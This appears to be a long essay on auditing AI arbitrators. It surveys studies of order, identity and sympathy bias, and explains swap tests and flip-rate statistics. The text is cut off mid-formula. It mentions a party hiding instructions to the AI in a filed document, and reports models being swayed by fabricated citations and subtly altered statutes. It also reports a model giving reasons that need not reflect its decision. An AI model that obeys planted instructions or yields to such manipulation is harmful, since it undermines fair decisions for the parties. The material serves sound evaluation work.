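Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a case closer to an arbitrator's ordinary work than a war crimes appeal is. In the case, Beatrice Parker is badly hurt in a crash while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has already valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law, as presented to the judges, caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap, so the choice of law changes the award by $500,000. The crash happened in one of these states and both friends lived in the other. Each judge had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applies.

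Rodgers has since moved to Wyoming or South Dakota, and Parker sues him there. Wyoming has a rule under which the judge applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard under which the judge weighs each state's connections to the case and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to it. Klerman and Spamann read South Dakota's precedents as favoring the state where both parties lived at the time of the accident, so they could designate a correct answer for every version. If the friends lived in Nebraska and crashed in Kansas, a Wyoming court should apply the Kansas cap and a South Dakota court should not. If they lived in Kansas and crashed in Nebraska, the answers are reversed.

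Finally, the researchers made either Parker or Rodgers the more sympathetic party, using details such as working as a paramedic, dealing drugs or caring for a sick aunt. Two courts, two accident locations and two choices of sympathetic party make eight versions.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the papers unchanged to GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, 25 times per version. The model chose the designated law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Sympathy had no detectable effect on the model or on the judges, who applied the cap in 33 percent of cases with a sympathetic defendant and 29 percent with a sympathetic plaintiff. In the war crimes appeal, by contrast, sympathy seemed to sway judges but not the model.

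To check whether GPT-5 might have seen the answers in its training data, Posner and Saran asked it where the materials came from. It could not identify the source, and several times it confidently credited the wrong law professor, Cass Sunstein. They also ran seven other models.

| Decision-maker | Chose the designated law | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | No errors |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | No errors |
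| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Did better under the rule than the standard |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Erred only under the standard |
| o4-mini | 79% | Accuracy varied with the accident's location |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Tended to avoid the cap; did better under the rule |
| Federal judges | 52% | Tended to avoid the cap |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | Tended to avoid the cap |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Always chose the law of the shared home state |

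None of the models showed a sympathy effect. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it applied the same legal test in both courts. A test that only swapped which party was sympathetic would have given it a perfect score. The experiment revealed the error because it also varied the court, which should have changed the decision. Any audit of an AI arbitrator can do the same by pairing each irrelevant change with a relevant one.

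### How often the judges were really wrong

Comparing GPT-5's 100 percent with the judges' 52 percent makes the judges look worse than they were, because GPT-5's runs were split evenly between the two courts while 48 of the 61 judges sat in South Dakota, where following the law was harder. Of those 48 judges, 22 (46 percent) chose the designated law, compared with ten of the 13 (77 percent) in Wyoming. Giving each of the eight versions equal weight would raise the judges' overall score to 61 percent.

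Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. Under its text, the state where both parties live is "likely" to have the closest relationship with the question of damages, and the other connections to consider include the place of injury. One judge applied Kansas law because the crash, the car rental, the hospital treatment and some inherited property were all in Kansas. This counts as an error in the experiment, but a lawyer could reasonably consider it a judgment call. If so, the only secure comparison is with the 13 judges in Wyoming.

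Many of the other departures were plain mistakes. In 14 of the 26 cases where the judges in South Dakota went against the designated law, they said that the parties lived in different states. They were looking at where the parties lived by the time of the lawsuit, but the legal test is where they lived at the time of the accident. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions, while GPT-5 never made it.

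Some judges may also have disliked the cap. The judges applied it in 31 percent of cases, although the designated law called for it in 46 percent. The case papers describe Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and a judge might think it unjust to take away two-thirds of her compensation whether or not she is likeable. Both judges who wrongly refused to apply Kansas law in Wyoming cited an exception for public policy. But Posner and Saran concede that the sample is too small to establish an aversion to caps.

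### Facts already found and parties on paper

In both experiments, the facts were already established. The war crimes appeal came with a statement of agreed facts, and the accident case with a previous judge's findings. Our contractor and client, by contrast, would spend most of their time arguing about whether the tiles were brittle and who had chosen them. An AI arbitrator could apply the law faultlessly to the facts it accepts but be too ready to accept the version given by the party it finds more appealing, and neither experiment could detect this.

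The parties also existed only as a few biographical details on paper. Nobody gave evidence, became upset or answered a question badly. Deciding a case whose file mentions a sick aunt is a different test from dealing with a party who deliberately plays on the decision-maker's emotions.

The 200 runs all come from one case, which GPT-5 decided in eight versions, 25 times each. They are good evidence of how consistently it decides that case, but an evaluator who wants to know how it handles disputes over contractors' invoices would learn more from running it once on each of 200 such disputes.

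### Is following the law a virtue?

In legal scholarship, a formalist judge is one who applies only the legal rules. Legal realists say that judges also respond to morality, policy and likely consequences, and many think judges should. Posner and Saran classify GPT-4o and GPT-5 as firmly formalist.

This is good news for people who value consistency, who can cite Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which Posner and Saran discuss. New York law required judges to base bail decisions on the risk that a defendant would flee. A statistical model predicted that risk better than the judges did, and following it could have cut jailing by about 42 percent without increasing crime. The judges did worse partly because many considered factors that the statute excluded, such as the seriousness of the charge.

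*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges in two fictional criminal cases, and finds that the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. The comparison somewhat favors the models, since 123 judges have more varied backgrounds than three models. Still, a sentence that depends on which judge is available is unfair to the defendant, whatever the cause.

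Posner is less impressed by consistency. Law is always incomplete, in his view, and judges who bend a rule when it would produce an absurd result help to keep the public's confidence. He makes much of the resemblance between GPT-4o and the students. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in a lecture in April 2026, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

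The comparison with students proves less than he suggests. Students lack experience of witnesses, lawyers and practical affairs, which is why we don't let them judge cases, but the experiment tested none of these. It tested only whether a defendant's later conduct should affect a question about the definition of a crime, and on that the students may have been right. It is also hard to credit the judges with tempering the law in the accident case when so many of them were wrong about where the parties lived.

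Posner's argument is weaker still for arbitration. Under Article 28 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, arbitrators may set the law aside and decide by general fairness only if the parties have expressly authorised it. Otherwise, the parties are entitled to an arbitrator who follows the law they chose, even when the result is harsh. An arbitrator who quietly bends that law for a likeable client does not give the contractor what he agreed to. But many contracts use words such as "reasonable" or "substantial", which no one can apply mechanically. To decide whether a three-week delay was reasonable, an arbitrator needs the kind of practical judgment Posner has in mind, which the experiments barely test.

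Posner and Saran's main suggestion is that a model is formalist because it learns from what judges write, and judges write as though only the law influenced their decisions. Developers may also have trained models to respect the rule of law. Both explanations are guesses. Llama 4 Scout presumably learned from much the same kind of text, yet sympathy affected its decisions in the war crimes appeal.

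### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The losing party in an arbitration usually receives written reasons, but the reasons given in the war crimes experiment would not have helped that party detect bias. None of the judges mentioned sympathy. They wrote about precedent, the statute and sometimes policy, as did the students. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99 percent of its decisions, compared with 61 percent for the judges. The defendant's character did affect GPT-4o's answers when it was playing the legal scholar, but it still did not mention sympathy.

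GPT-4o could also change its reasons without changing its decision. Posner and Saran took the version in which it had always upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction and told it to follow various judicial philosophies, and it upheld the conviction under every one. It gave a legalistic explanation when told to be a formalist, but wrote about the realities of modern warfare and the need to hold commanders accountable when told to be a realist. The ease with which it produced either explanation is a reason to share Posner's doubt, expressed in the same lecture, about whether the stated reasons are "the motivations for their actual decisions", although both sets of reasons may honestly support the same result, as they might for a human judge.

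Reasons are still useful because they let the client see whether the arbitrator misread the invoice or overlooked a photograph, and they let a reviewer check the law. Posner and Saran read GPT-5's opinions in the accident case and found them clear and accurate throughout. But an evaluator needs a swap test to find out whether sympathy affected the result.

### The dispute over reliability

The law scholars James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argue that LLMs are not yet fit for use by judges. They mainly criticize asking a chatbot what a legal text means. One federal appellate judge did this to help decide whether putting in a trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, as the University of Chicago Law School recounts. The three scholars say the answers are brittle and often arbitrary, so a small change in the method can produce a different result. They also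 say that a fluent and persuasive reply does not show that the model has found the meaning of the policy, and that advocates of the practice have not explained what would.

Other researchers have found similar instability. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which of two parties should win in a series of disputes. Even with randomness set to zero, some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions when asked them again. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* adds that answers shift with the wording of the prompt and that models often disagree with one another.

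Posner and Saran respond to this work in *Silicon Formalism*. They accept Choi's point that repeated runs of one model are more like repeated answers from one person than answers from a panel of judges. To test sensitivity to wording, they told GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment and that the researchers had deliberately chosen facts such as the parties' sympathetic traits. GPT-5 again chose the designated law every time. This result answers the charge of unreliability, but only for one model, one dispute and one alternative prompt. It does not address the second gap, because the score still depends on accepting Klerman and Spamann's reading of South Dakota law.

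The findings may be compatible, since a model can be consistent in a clear dispute and inconsistent in a close one. Sympathy can also change more decisions when the dispute is close. Suppose a sympathetic client has twice the odds of winning that an unsympathetic one would have. If the law is so clear that the unsympathetic client would win one run in a thousand, the sympathetic one would win about two, and an experiment with 200 runs would probably detect nothing. If the unsympathetic client would win half the time, the sympathetic one would win two-thirds of the time. GPT-5's perfect record in the accident case therefore doesn't show how it would treat a sympathetic party when the law is evenly balanced. GPT-4o's decisions did vary when the precedent favoured reversal, but with 25 runs of each version, Posner and Saran could easily have missed a bias of ten percentage points.

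For cases like these, Posner told his audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". An evaluator can at least test whether sympathy for a party changes an AI's decisions in such cases. In the invoice dispute, the evaluator would adjust the evidence about the tiles until the model finds for the contractor in about half of its runs, then add that the client is caring for a sick aunt and see whether that proportion changes.

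## Changing the parties' identity or the order of argument

A swap test changes an irrelevant feature of a case and checks whether the AI's decision changes. The test might add that the client has a sick aunt, change a party's name, or switch which side's case the AI reads first.

### Running a swap test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the order of the briefs affects an AI arbitrator.

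1. Collect files that resemble the disputes the system will decide.
2. Make two versions of each file that differ only in the order of the briefs.
3. Run each version in a fresh session, under the instructions and settings that customers will use, and record the winner and the sum awarded.
4. Run one of the versions again, unchanged.
5. Count the disputes in which the winner changed, and note which way each one went.

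The flip rate is the share of disputes in which the winner changes. The directional effect is how much more often a side wins when the AI reads its case first instead of second, or when the side has one identity instead of another.

The unchanged repeat is needed because LLMs can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the AI finds for the contractor in 90 percent of runs on a file, whichever brief comes first. Two runs will disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so a swap test on 200 such files would show about 36 flips even though the order made no difference. The unchanged repeats would also show about 36, so the evaluator would know not to attribute the flips to the order. Random variation is equally likely to flip a decision in either direction, so it raises the flip rate but not, on average, the directional effect.

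### Thirty changed winners in 200 disputes

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI 200 disputes twice, once with each side's argument first. The winner stays the same in 170 disputes and changes in 30, a flip rate of 15 percent. The side read first wins both times in 22 of those 30, and the side read second wins both times in the other eight. A side therefore wins 14 more of the 200 disputes when the AI reads its argument first than when it reads it second, a directional effect of seven percentage points.

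McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, checks whether chance could easily produce a split as uneven as 22 to 8. It ignores the 170 disputes that did not flip. If the AI favoured neither position, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

(22 − 8)² / (22 + 8) = 196 / 30 ≈ 6.5

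This is a chi-squared value with one degree of freedom, and chance would produce one at least this large about 1 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.01). Calculating the coin-toss probability exactly gives 1.6 percent.

So the evaluator has good evidence that the AI favours the side it reads first, at least in disputes like these. If the unchanged repeats produced 16 changes of winner, random variation probably explains about 16 of the 30 flips, eight in each direction, and the order explains the other 14. The test doesn't show which decision was right in any of the 30 disputes. It also assumes 200 separate disputes, not 20 disputes reworded ten times each.

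A high p-value does not show that the system is reliable either. If the flips had split 15 to 15, the test would have found no significant difference, yet the winner would still have changed in 15 percent of disputes. Counting winners can also miss changes in the size of the award, so the evaluator should compare the sums too. For example, the contractor might win both times but receive $1,800 instead of $3,000 when the client's brief comes first.

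### Altering 1,100 criminal judgments

*LLMs on Trial* applied this method to identity and procedure on a large scale. The researchers took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one attribute at a time, either by replacing the sentence that stated it or by adding a sentence if the judgment had none. For example, the defendant has no savings in one version and a million yuan in another. The 65 attributes had 161 values in total, which made 177,100 versions. They left out crimes for which an attribute is legally relevant, such as bribery, where the defendant's occupation matters.

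Twenty-five of the 65 attributes describe the defendant, the victim or the crime, including gender, ethnicity, education, religion and wealth. The other 40 concern procedure, including personal traits of the judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer, the level of the court, and whether the defendant asked for a judge to step aside. Each model played a Chinese judge and gave a sentence in months. The 16 models came out between January 2024 and January 2025, and most were small or mid-sized and lacked extended reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

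The study has three measures.

- Inconsistency is how often the sentence changes when an attribute changes.
- Bias is a systematic shift in one direction, such as shorter sentences for women.
- Unequal error means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another. If the real sentence is 150 months and a model gives men 100 and women 200, it is biased, but its error is equal for both.

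With randomness set to zero, 15 of the models had inconsistency rates between 7.5 and 58.8 percent, with a median of 17 percent. These rates count even a one-month difference as a change, and they include random variation. When the researchers raised the randomness setting to 1, the rate for Microsoft's Phi 4 rose from 17 to 77 percent. The swaps mattered no more than before, so most of the higher figure must be noise.

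The researchers tested each model for bias on 96 changes of attribute, using a threshold that about ten changes would cross by chance. For Phi 4, 39 changes crossed it, and 14 of the 15 models had more crossings than chance could plausibly explain. Some of the effects were small. GLM-4, a Chinese model, gave penniless defendants sentences about 5 percent shorter than defendants with a million yuan, or about three months less on a five-year sentence. It gave women sentences about 3 percent shorter than men's.

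The only model without significant bias overall, LFM 40B, was also the most inconsistent, at 58.8 percent. Its sentences may have varied too much for the test to detect a bias. More generally, the study found fewer detectable biases in less consistent models. An evaluator should therefore check that a system is consistent before crediting it for passing a bias test.

Fourteen models also showed unequal error. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months on average, so none was close to usable as a judge. The more accurate models tended to be more biased, possibly because a model that learns how judges sentence also learns their prejudices. For example, where a defendant's gender had a significant effect, the models were generally more lenient to women, and earlier research found the same leniency in human decision-makers.

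Some attributes in the study may be relevant to the decision. The level of the court produced some of the most frequent biases, but higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model could reasonably treat the court as evidence of the crime's severity. The client's identity can also be relevant in an invoice dispute, because in many countries the applicable law depends on whether the client is a consumer or a property developer.

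### Which side the AI reads first

The best evidence on the effect of order in two-sided legal disputes comes from Suttle and Lillis's *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026). They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, and had LLMs write arguments for each side. They then gave 20 model set-ups the facts and one argument per side, and repeated the test with the parties and their arguments in reverse order.

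The table covers six of the set-ups. The number of flips in each direction is calculated from the percentages that Suttle and Lillis report, which are consistent with 116 pairs of runs per set-up. The last column estimates how often two runs would disagree if nothing were changed between them, based on a separate check in which the models decided the same appeals repeatedly without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97 percent of the time in that check, so two of its runs would disagree between 3 and 6 percent of the time, depending on whether its unusual answers were concentrated in a few appeals.

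| Model | Flip rate | Flips towards side read first | Flips towards side read second | Expected from random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 8 | 5 | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11 | 9 | 7–13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 3 | 18 | 3–6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22% | 2 | 23 | 11–20% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner 3.1 | 24% | 22 | 6 | 12–21% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 35 | 32 | 28–40% |

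Suttle and Lillis conclude that reversing the order of argument nearly always changed the result more than random variation did. That is right for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but doubtful for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose 13 flips are about as many as two runs of the same prompt would produce. Settling the question would require repeated runs of the full prompts, including the arguments, because the arguments could make a model more or less stable.

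Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a significant order effect depends on the test. Of its 21 flips, 18 favoured the side it read second, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.001. Suttle and Lillis report 0.057 for the same set-up, just short of significance, because they tested whether the first side won half of all 232 runs. That includes the 95 pairs that did not flip, which dilute the effect because each gives both positions one win. By their test, seven of the 20 set-ups significantly favoured one position, two of them the first and five the second. They count an eighth, from Gemini, but the figures they report for Gemini show no such preference. Both tests overstate the certainty because all the pairs come from only 15 appeals.

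GPT-5-nano, by contrast, showed almost no directional effect, so it would have passed a test that measured only direction. But it disagreed with itself slightly more than half the time, which makes it no more consistent than a coin toss.

These appeals were hard enough to divide experienced judges, so flip rates should be lower in clear-cut disputes, though few of those reach an arbitrator.

Outside law, stronger models tend to be less sensitive to order. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested small, fast models that choose between fixed options without writing text. When they picked the better of two answers, reversing the order flipped 8 to 13 percent of verdicts for the strongest models and 39 percent for a weak one. Five of the models gave the same verdict at least 96 percent of the time when the identical prompt was repeated, so random variation explains little of this. *When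 the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and flip rate across eight models, although on just one dataset. But larger models are not always less sensitive to order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models chose the better of two summaries, and their flip rates ranged from 24 percent for GPT-OSS-120b to 53 percent for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1.

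The way an evaluator reads the verdict can also create an order effect. A quick method is to check which answer the model gives the highest probability as the first word of its reply, without letting it write anything. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested this method on 924 comparisons in which the model would not have opened with a verdict. The quick method gave a flip rate of 90 percent, while letting the model finish its answer gave 47.5 percent. An AI arbitrator that writes reasoned awards should therefore be tested on its complete awards.

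### Names, dialect and irrelevant facts

Recent models seem to change few of their decisions when only a name changes. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 11 models short invented scenarios from ten fields, including criminal sentencing and the merits of legal cases. Changing a name or another sign of identity, such as "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington", flipped 2.2 percent of decisions on average. Changing the prestige of a source flipped 5.8 percent, and rewording a fact without changing its meaning, such as "95% survived" to "5% died", flipped 5.0 percent.

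Basu and Chakraborty also estimated a baseline by changing only punctuation or a single synonym, which flipped about 5 percent of decisions. By that standard, names had no effect and the other two changes had almost none. But one baseline cannot suit every model, since three of the 11 flipped on fewer than 2 percent of all swaps. The samples were also small, so Claude Opus 4.6's lack of flips in 100 identity swaps is compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent. And the prestige of a source is sometimes relevant, since an arbitrator may properly trust a report on the cracked tiles more if it comes from a materials engineer than from an anonymous blog.

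A model that ignores names may still react to how a party writes. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text mentioned race, but made negative judgments when only dialect implied it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that bias against tweets in African American Vernacular English grew when a model compared them directly with tweets in standard English. An AI arbitrator makes the same kind of comparison when it reads the contractor's statement alongside the client's. To test for this bias, an evaluator could write the client's statement in two dialects, but would need a speaker of both to confirm that the facts match.

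Identity tests can also raise false alarms. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine models compare résumés that differed only in hints of ethnic background. When the models had to pick a winner, candidates from minority groups appeared to be selected only 39 percent as often as Anglo candidates. Much of this gap came from a strong preference for whichever résumé came first. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, the gap disappeared, and seven of the nine models called at least 94 percent of the pairs equal. An arbitrator usually can't declare a tie, but in law the side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. A swap test should state who has that burden and leave it with the same party in both versions.

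Irrelevant statements can change a model's answers too. Carissa Chen put 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. Telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected its answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable, according to Harvard Law School. Answers also changed over a few months, so an audit of a commercial model can go out of date even if no one announces a new version.

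This kind of instability could particularly hurt people without lawyers, who often don't know which facts to leave out. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) imitated their filings by padding legal questions with scenic description, which affected OpenAI models differently, sometimes in opposite directions. Scenic description should be easy to ignore, and a client is more likely to write about her previous contractor or the price of her kitchen. *OpenExempt* (2026), a set of legal test questions, includes more plausible distractions like these, such as property the debtor does not own. False citations differ from both kinds of distraction because the party who supplies them wants the AI to rely on them.

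### Removing names

The obvious remedy for an identity effect is to hide the parties' identities. California has tried this with prosecutors, who must make an initial charging decision from a police report without names, skin colour or explicit mentions of race. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested the AI software that at least half of the state's prosecutors' offices use to remove these details. The software missed at least one required item in only 3.3 percent of reports.

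Walia and colleagues then tested how well a statistical model could guess race from what was left. Given two full reports from the same county, one about a White person and one about a non-White person, the model would pick out the non-White person 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Redacting what the law requires lowers this to 70 percent, and also redacting locations, hairstyles and eye colour lowers it to 63 percent. They would leave some clues in deliberately. A victim's words in dialect may reveal race, but the prosecutor needs to know what the victim said. The client's emails about the tiles raise the same difficulty, because they are evidence of what she agreed to.

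Hiding a company's identity is even harder. A repeat player's standard contract could identify the company even with its name removed, and the AI can't decide the dispute without reading the contract. If the AI can search the web, it may also be able to work out who the people in the dispute are. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave AI agents film ratings from a Netflix dataset with the names removed. Even with very few clues per person, the agents identified 79 percent of the people, compared with 56 percent for an older matching method.

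A model can infer someone's background without using it. In Chen and Xiao's study, models correctly inferred the background behind 76 percent of the résumés, even though none listed a foreign language. But when the models scored each résumé separately, background changed the score by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Failed masking is a reason to run a swap test on the masked files, but it does not prove bias.

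*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that masking generally made models less accurate, and that the more capable models lost the most accuracy. Replacing names with invented ones did less harm than deleting them, probably because the model could still tell people apart. Even with masking, an arbitration body would need someone who knows the real names to check whether a party is a customer of the AI's vendor.

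Basu and Chakraborty tried a stricter separation, in which the model filled in a form with the relevant facts and a simple program with fixed rules made the decision. Flip rates fell for seven of nine models, and Kimi-K2.5's fell from 5.5 percent to zero. GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7 to 6.2 percent, probably because it filled in the form inconsistently. Fixed rules could work for a late payment fee, but not for deciding whether three weeks is an unreasonable delay.

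### Deciding in both orders

The usual remedy for order effects is to decide every dispute in both orders and keep the result if the two decisions match. If they don't, the system can average its estimates. Suppose it gives the contractor a 90 percent chance of deserving to win when it reads his argument first and a 30 percent chance when it reads his argument second. The average is 60 percent, so he wins. A more cautious system would send such disputes to a human, including 30 of the 200 in the earlier example.

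Averaging removes the advantage of going first but not any other bias. An AI that favours contractors in both orders will have a flip rate of zero and still treat clients unfairly. As *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) puts it, such methods "average a model's preferences rather than correct them". Averaging can also make the audit useless. If a system always decides in both orders and averages the results, swapping the briefs only repeats the same two readings, so the test will find little or nothing, however strongly the order affects each reading. The evaluator therefore needs to see the separate decisions made before averaging.

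Real case files are also more complicated than two briefs. Four documents can appear in 24 orders, and some of those are hard to follow because a reply comes before the argument it answers. Some changes in the AI's decision may come from this confusion rather than from a bias based on where an argument appears.

### Asking several models

A panel of three arbitrators is common in large human disputes, and an AI panel would be cheap. But a majority vote helps only if the members make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers, one better than the other. The models chose correctly 92 percent of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time, but it was right 93 percent of the time.

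The reason is that the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. Hossain and colleagues calculate the equivalent number of independent judges by dividing the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × the correlation, which for these three gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth only about two independent votes on a different task, judging how one sentence relates to another. Neither study used legal disputes, but both are reasons to doubt that a unanimous AI panel is much more reliable than one of its members.

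Adding weaker models makes a panel more varied but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9. But its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, less often than that of the panel of three.

A panel could still help with order effects, because models differ in which position they favour. DeepSeek-reasoner favoured the side it read first and Claude Haiku 4.5 the side it read second, so their biases might partly cancel out. Identity effects are less likely to cancel. If every member has learned from similar text to be more lenient to women, the panel will be too, and the members' agreement will make its decision look more trustworthy. A swap test on the panel's final decisions could reveal this bias, but only if the evaluator swaps the parties' genders.

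## Whether one side can steer the result

A party chooses what to file, though it usually can't choose its name or whose brief the AI reads first. The client with the cracked tiles could cite a court decision that doesn't exist, describe her distress at length, or write her brief with a better AI than the contractor used. An evaluator needs to know which of these choices change an AI arbitrator's decision and which ones should change it.

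### Persuasion and manipulation

Parties write briefs to change the arbitrator's mind, so some influence is legitimate. Suttle and Lillis point out that judges must be open to compelling arguments to give each side a fair hearing, but if they always agree with the more convincing advocate, they leave the decision to the advocates. A workable distinction is that a party persuades by giving the arbitrator a reason that bears on the merits, such as a clause in the contract, and manipulates by changing the decision in some other way.

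The ordinary means of manipulation take no technical skill.

- False citations: the client cites a case that does not exist, or one that decided something else.
- Confident tone: the contractor writes that the tiles were "indisputably" the client's choice.
- Length: one side files 80 pages about a $3,000 debt.
- Emotional framing: the client dwells on how the delay ruined her mother's visit.
- Selective evidence: the client files photographs of the cracks but leaves out the email in which she picked the tiles.
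- Unequal AI help: one side's brief comes from a much better model.

Only the false citation is always improper, since people who are right often sound confident and a brief may be long because the facts are complicated. A system that reads only the parties' filings has little to check them against. If the client leaves out her email and the contractor has lost his copy, the file looks the same as if she had never sent it. A human arbitrator could at least question her at a hearing.

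A party might also hide instructions to the AI in a document it files. Models differ greatly in how often they follow such instructions, so an arbitration body should test its own system.

### The reversal rate

The reversal rate is the share of decisions that change when an evaluator alters one side's submission without changing its merits. Suppose an AI has decided 200 invoice disputes for the contractor. The evaluator adds a false citation to each client's brief and runs the disputes again. If the client now wins 50 of them, the reversal rate is 25 percent. Running the original briefs again shows how many of those reversals could be due to random variation, as in a swap test.

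A system that ignores the briefs will also have a low reversal rate. The evaluator should therefore pair the false citation with a change that ought to matter, such as adding a genuine email in which the contractor recommended the brittle tile.

### False citations and angry language

In November 2026, Subramanian measured how often such changes alter the verdicts of AI judges. Each judge saw a question with a better and a worse answer and picked one. It then chose again after one answer had changed, for example with a false reference to a book or a web address added to the worse one. Subramanian tested each type of change on 150 pairs of answers. Four of the judges in the table are generative LLMs, and the fifth, Kev-4B, is a small decision model, which picks an option without writing text.

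| Judge | Book added to worse answer | Web address added to worse answer | Worse answer made longer | Better answer made angry | Better answer made sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 31% | 28% | 6% | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 33% | 32% | 3% | 91% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 29% | 30% | 3% | 86% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 31% | 27% | 3% | 91% | 58% |
| Kev-4B | 24% | 17% | 1% | 60% | 93% |

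Adding false citations to the worse answer changed about 30 percent of the generative judges' verdicts, and reasoning made little difference. Most of these verdicts probably switched to the answer with the citation. Opus 5.5 picked the better answer in 89 percent of the unaltered pairs, and the citations changed 31 percent of its verdicts. If the pairs with citations were typical, at most 11 of those 31 percentage points can be switches to the better answer, so at least 20 were switches to the worse one. Subramanian did not run the generative judges twice on identical prompts to measure random variation, but lengthening the worse answer changed only 3 to 6 percent of verdicts, which suggests that random variation was small.

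The same judges were good at noticing bad reasoning. When the better answer contained an inserted fallacy, they turned against it 89 to 97 percent of the time. A careful reader can find a fallacy in the text itself but has to look up a citation to learn that it is false, and these judges saw only the two answers.

Emotional language hurt the answer that used it. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone reversed most verdicts, although an audit by two of the models found that the substance had nearly always stayed the same. Part of this effect may be reasonable, since the judges had instructions to consider helpfulness and an angry reply to a question is less helpful, but anger doesn't make a legal brief less true. If the effect carries over to disputes, it will harm upset people who write their own statements more than companies whose lawyers write calmly.

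Unsupported claims of confidence rarely changed a correct verdict. In a separate test, the worse answer ended with a claim that its author had double-checked every step. This reversed 5 percent of Haiku's correct verdicts and about 1 percent or less of the other generative judges'. The judges were told to ignore such claims, so a system without that instruction might do worse.

None of these pairs was a real dispute. There was no opposing party to object that the book did not exist, and the judges gave only a verdict and a probability. An arbitrator that must write reasons might examine a citation more closely or just repeat it in the award.

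### Altered legal texts

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU legislation affects another, for example by repealing it. The models answered 44 to 71 percent correctly from memory and 68 to 98 percent when given the genuine texts. The researchers then subtly altered the texts, changing a date or the scope of an exception without stating a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to between 13 and 32 percent, which for most models was worse than guessing among the four options.

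Altering a fifth of the passages cut GPT-OSS 20B's score from 88 percent with genuine texts to about 36 percent. When all the passages were altered, the larger GPT-OSS 120B did no better than the 20B model. The most resistant model was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest. Molfetta and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more likely to rationalise whatever text they receive.

The models were not clearly wrong to trust the texts. The prompt allowed them to discount misleading material, but a model that recalls a regulation imprecisely should normally rely on an official-looking copy instead. An arbitration body should therefore have the AI fetch statutes from an official source rather than use the copy a party files. This would not help with private documents such as the contractor's emails, which have no official copy.

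### When one side has the better AI

Suttle and Lillis tested unequal help on the same 15 split appeals they used to study order effects. Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Each wrote 300 arguments, half for each side. In every trial, two different advocates were randomly assigned to the sides, and a judge model read the facts and one argument from each advocate. Each advocate had the stronger case about half the time, so it should have won about half its trials if the quality of advocacy made no difference.

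They define a judge's pairwise persuadability as the distance from that even split:

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

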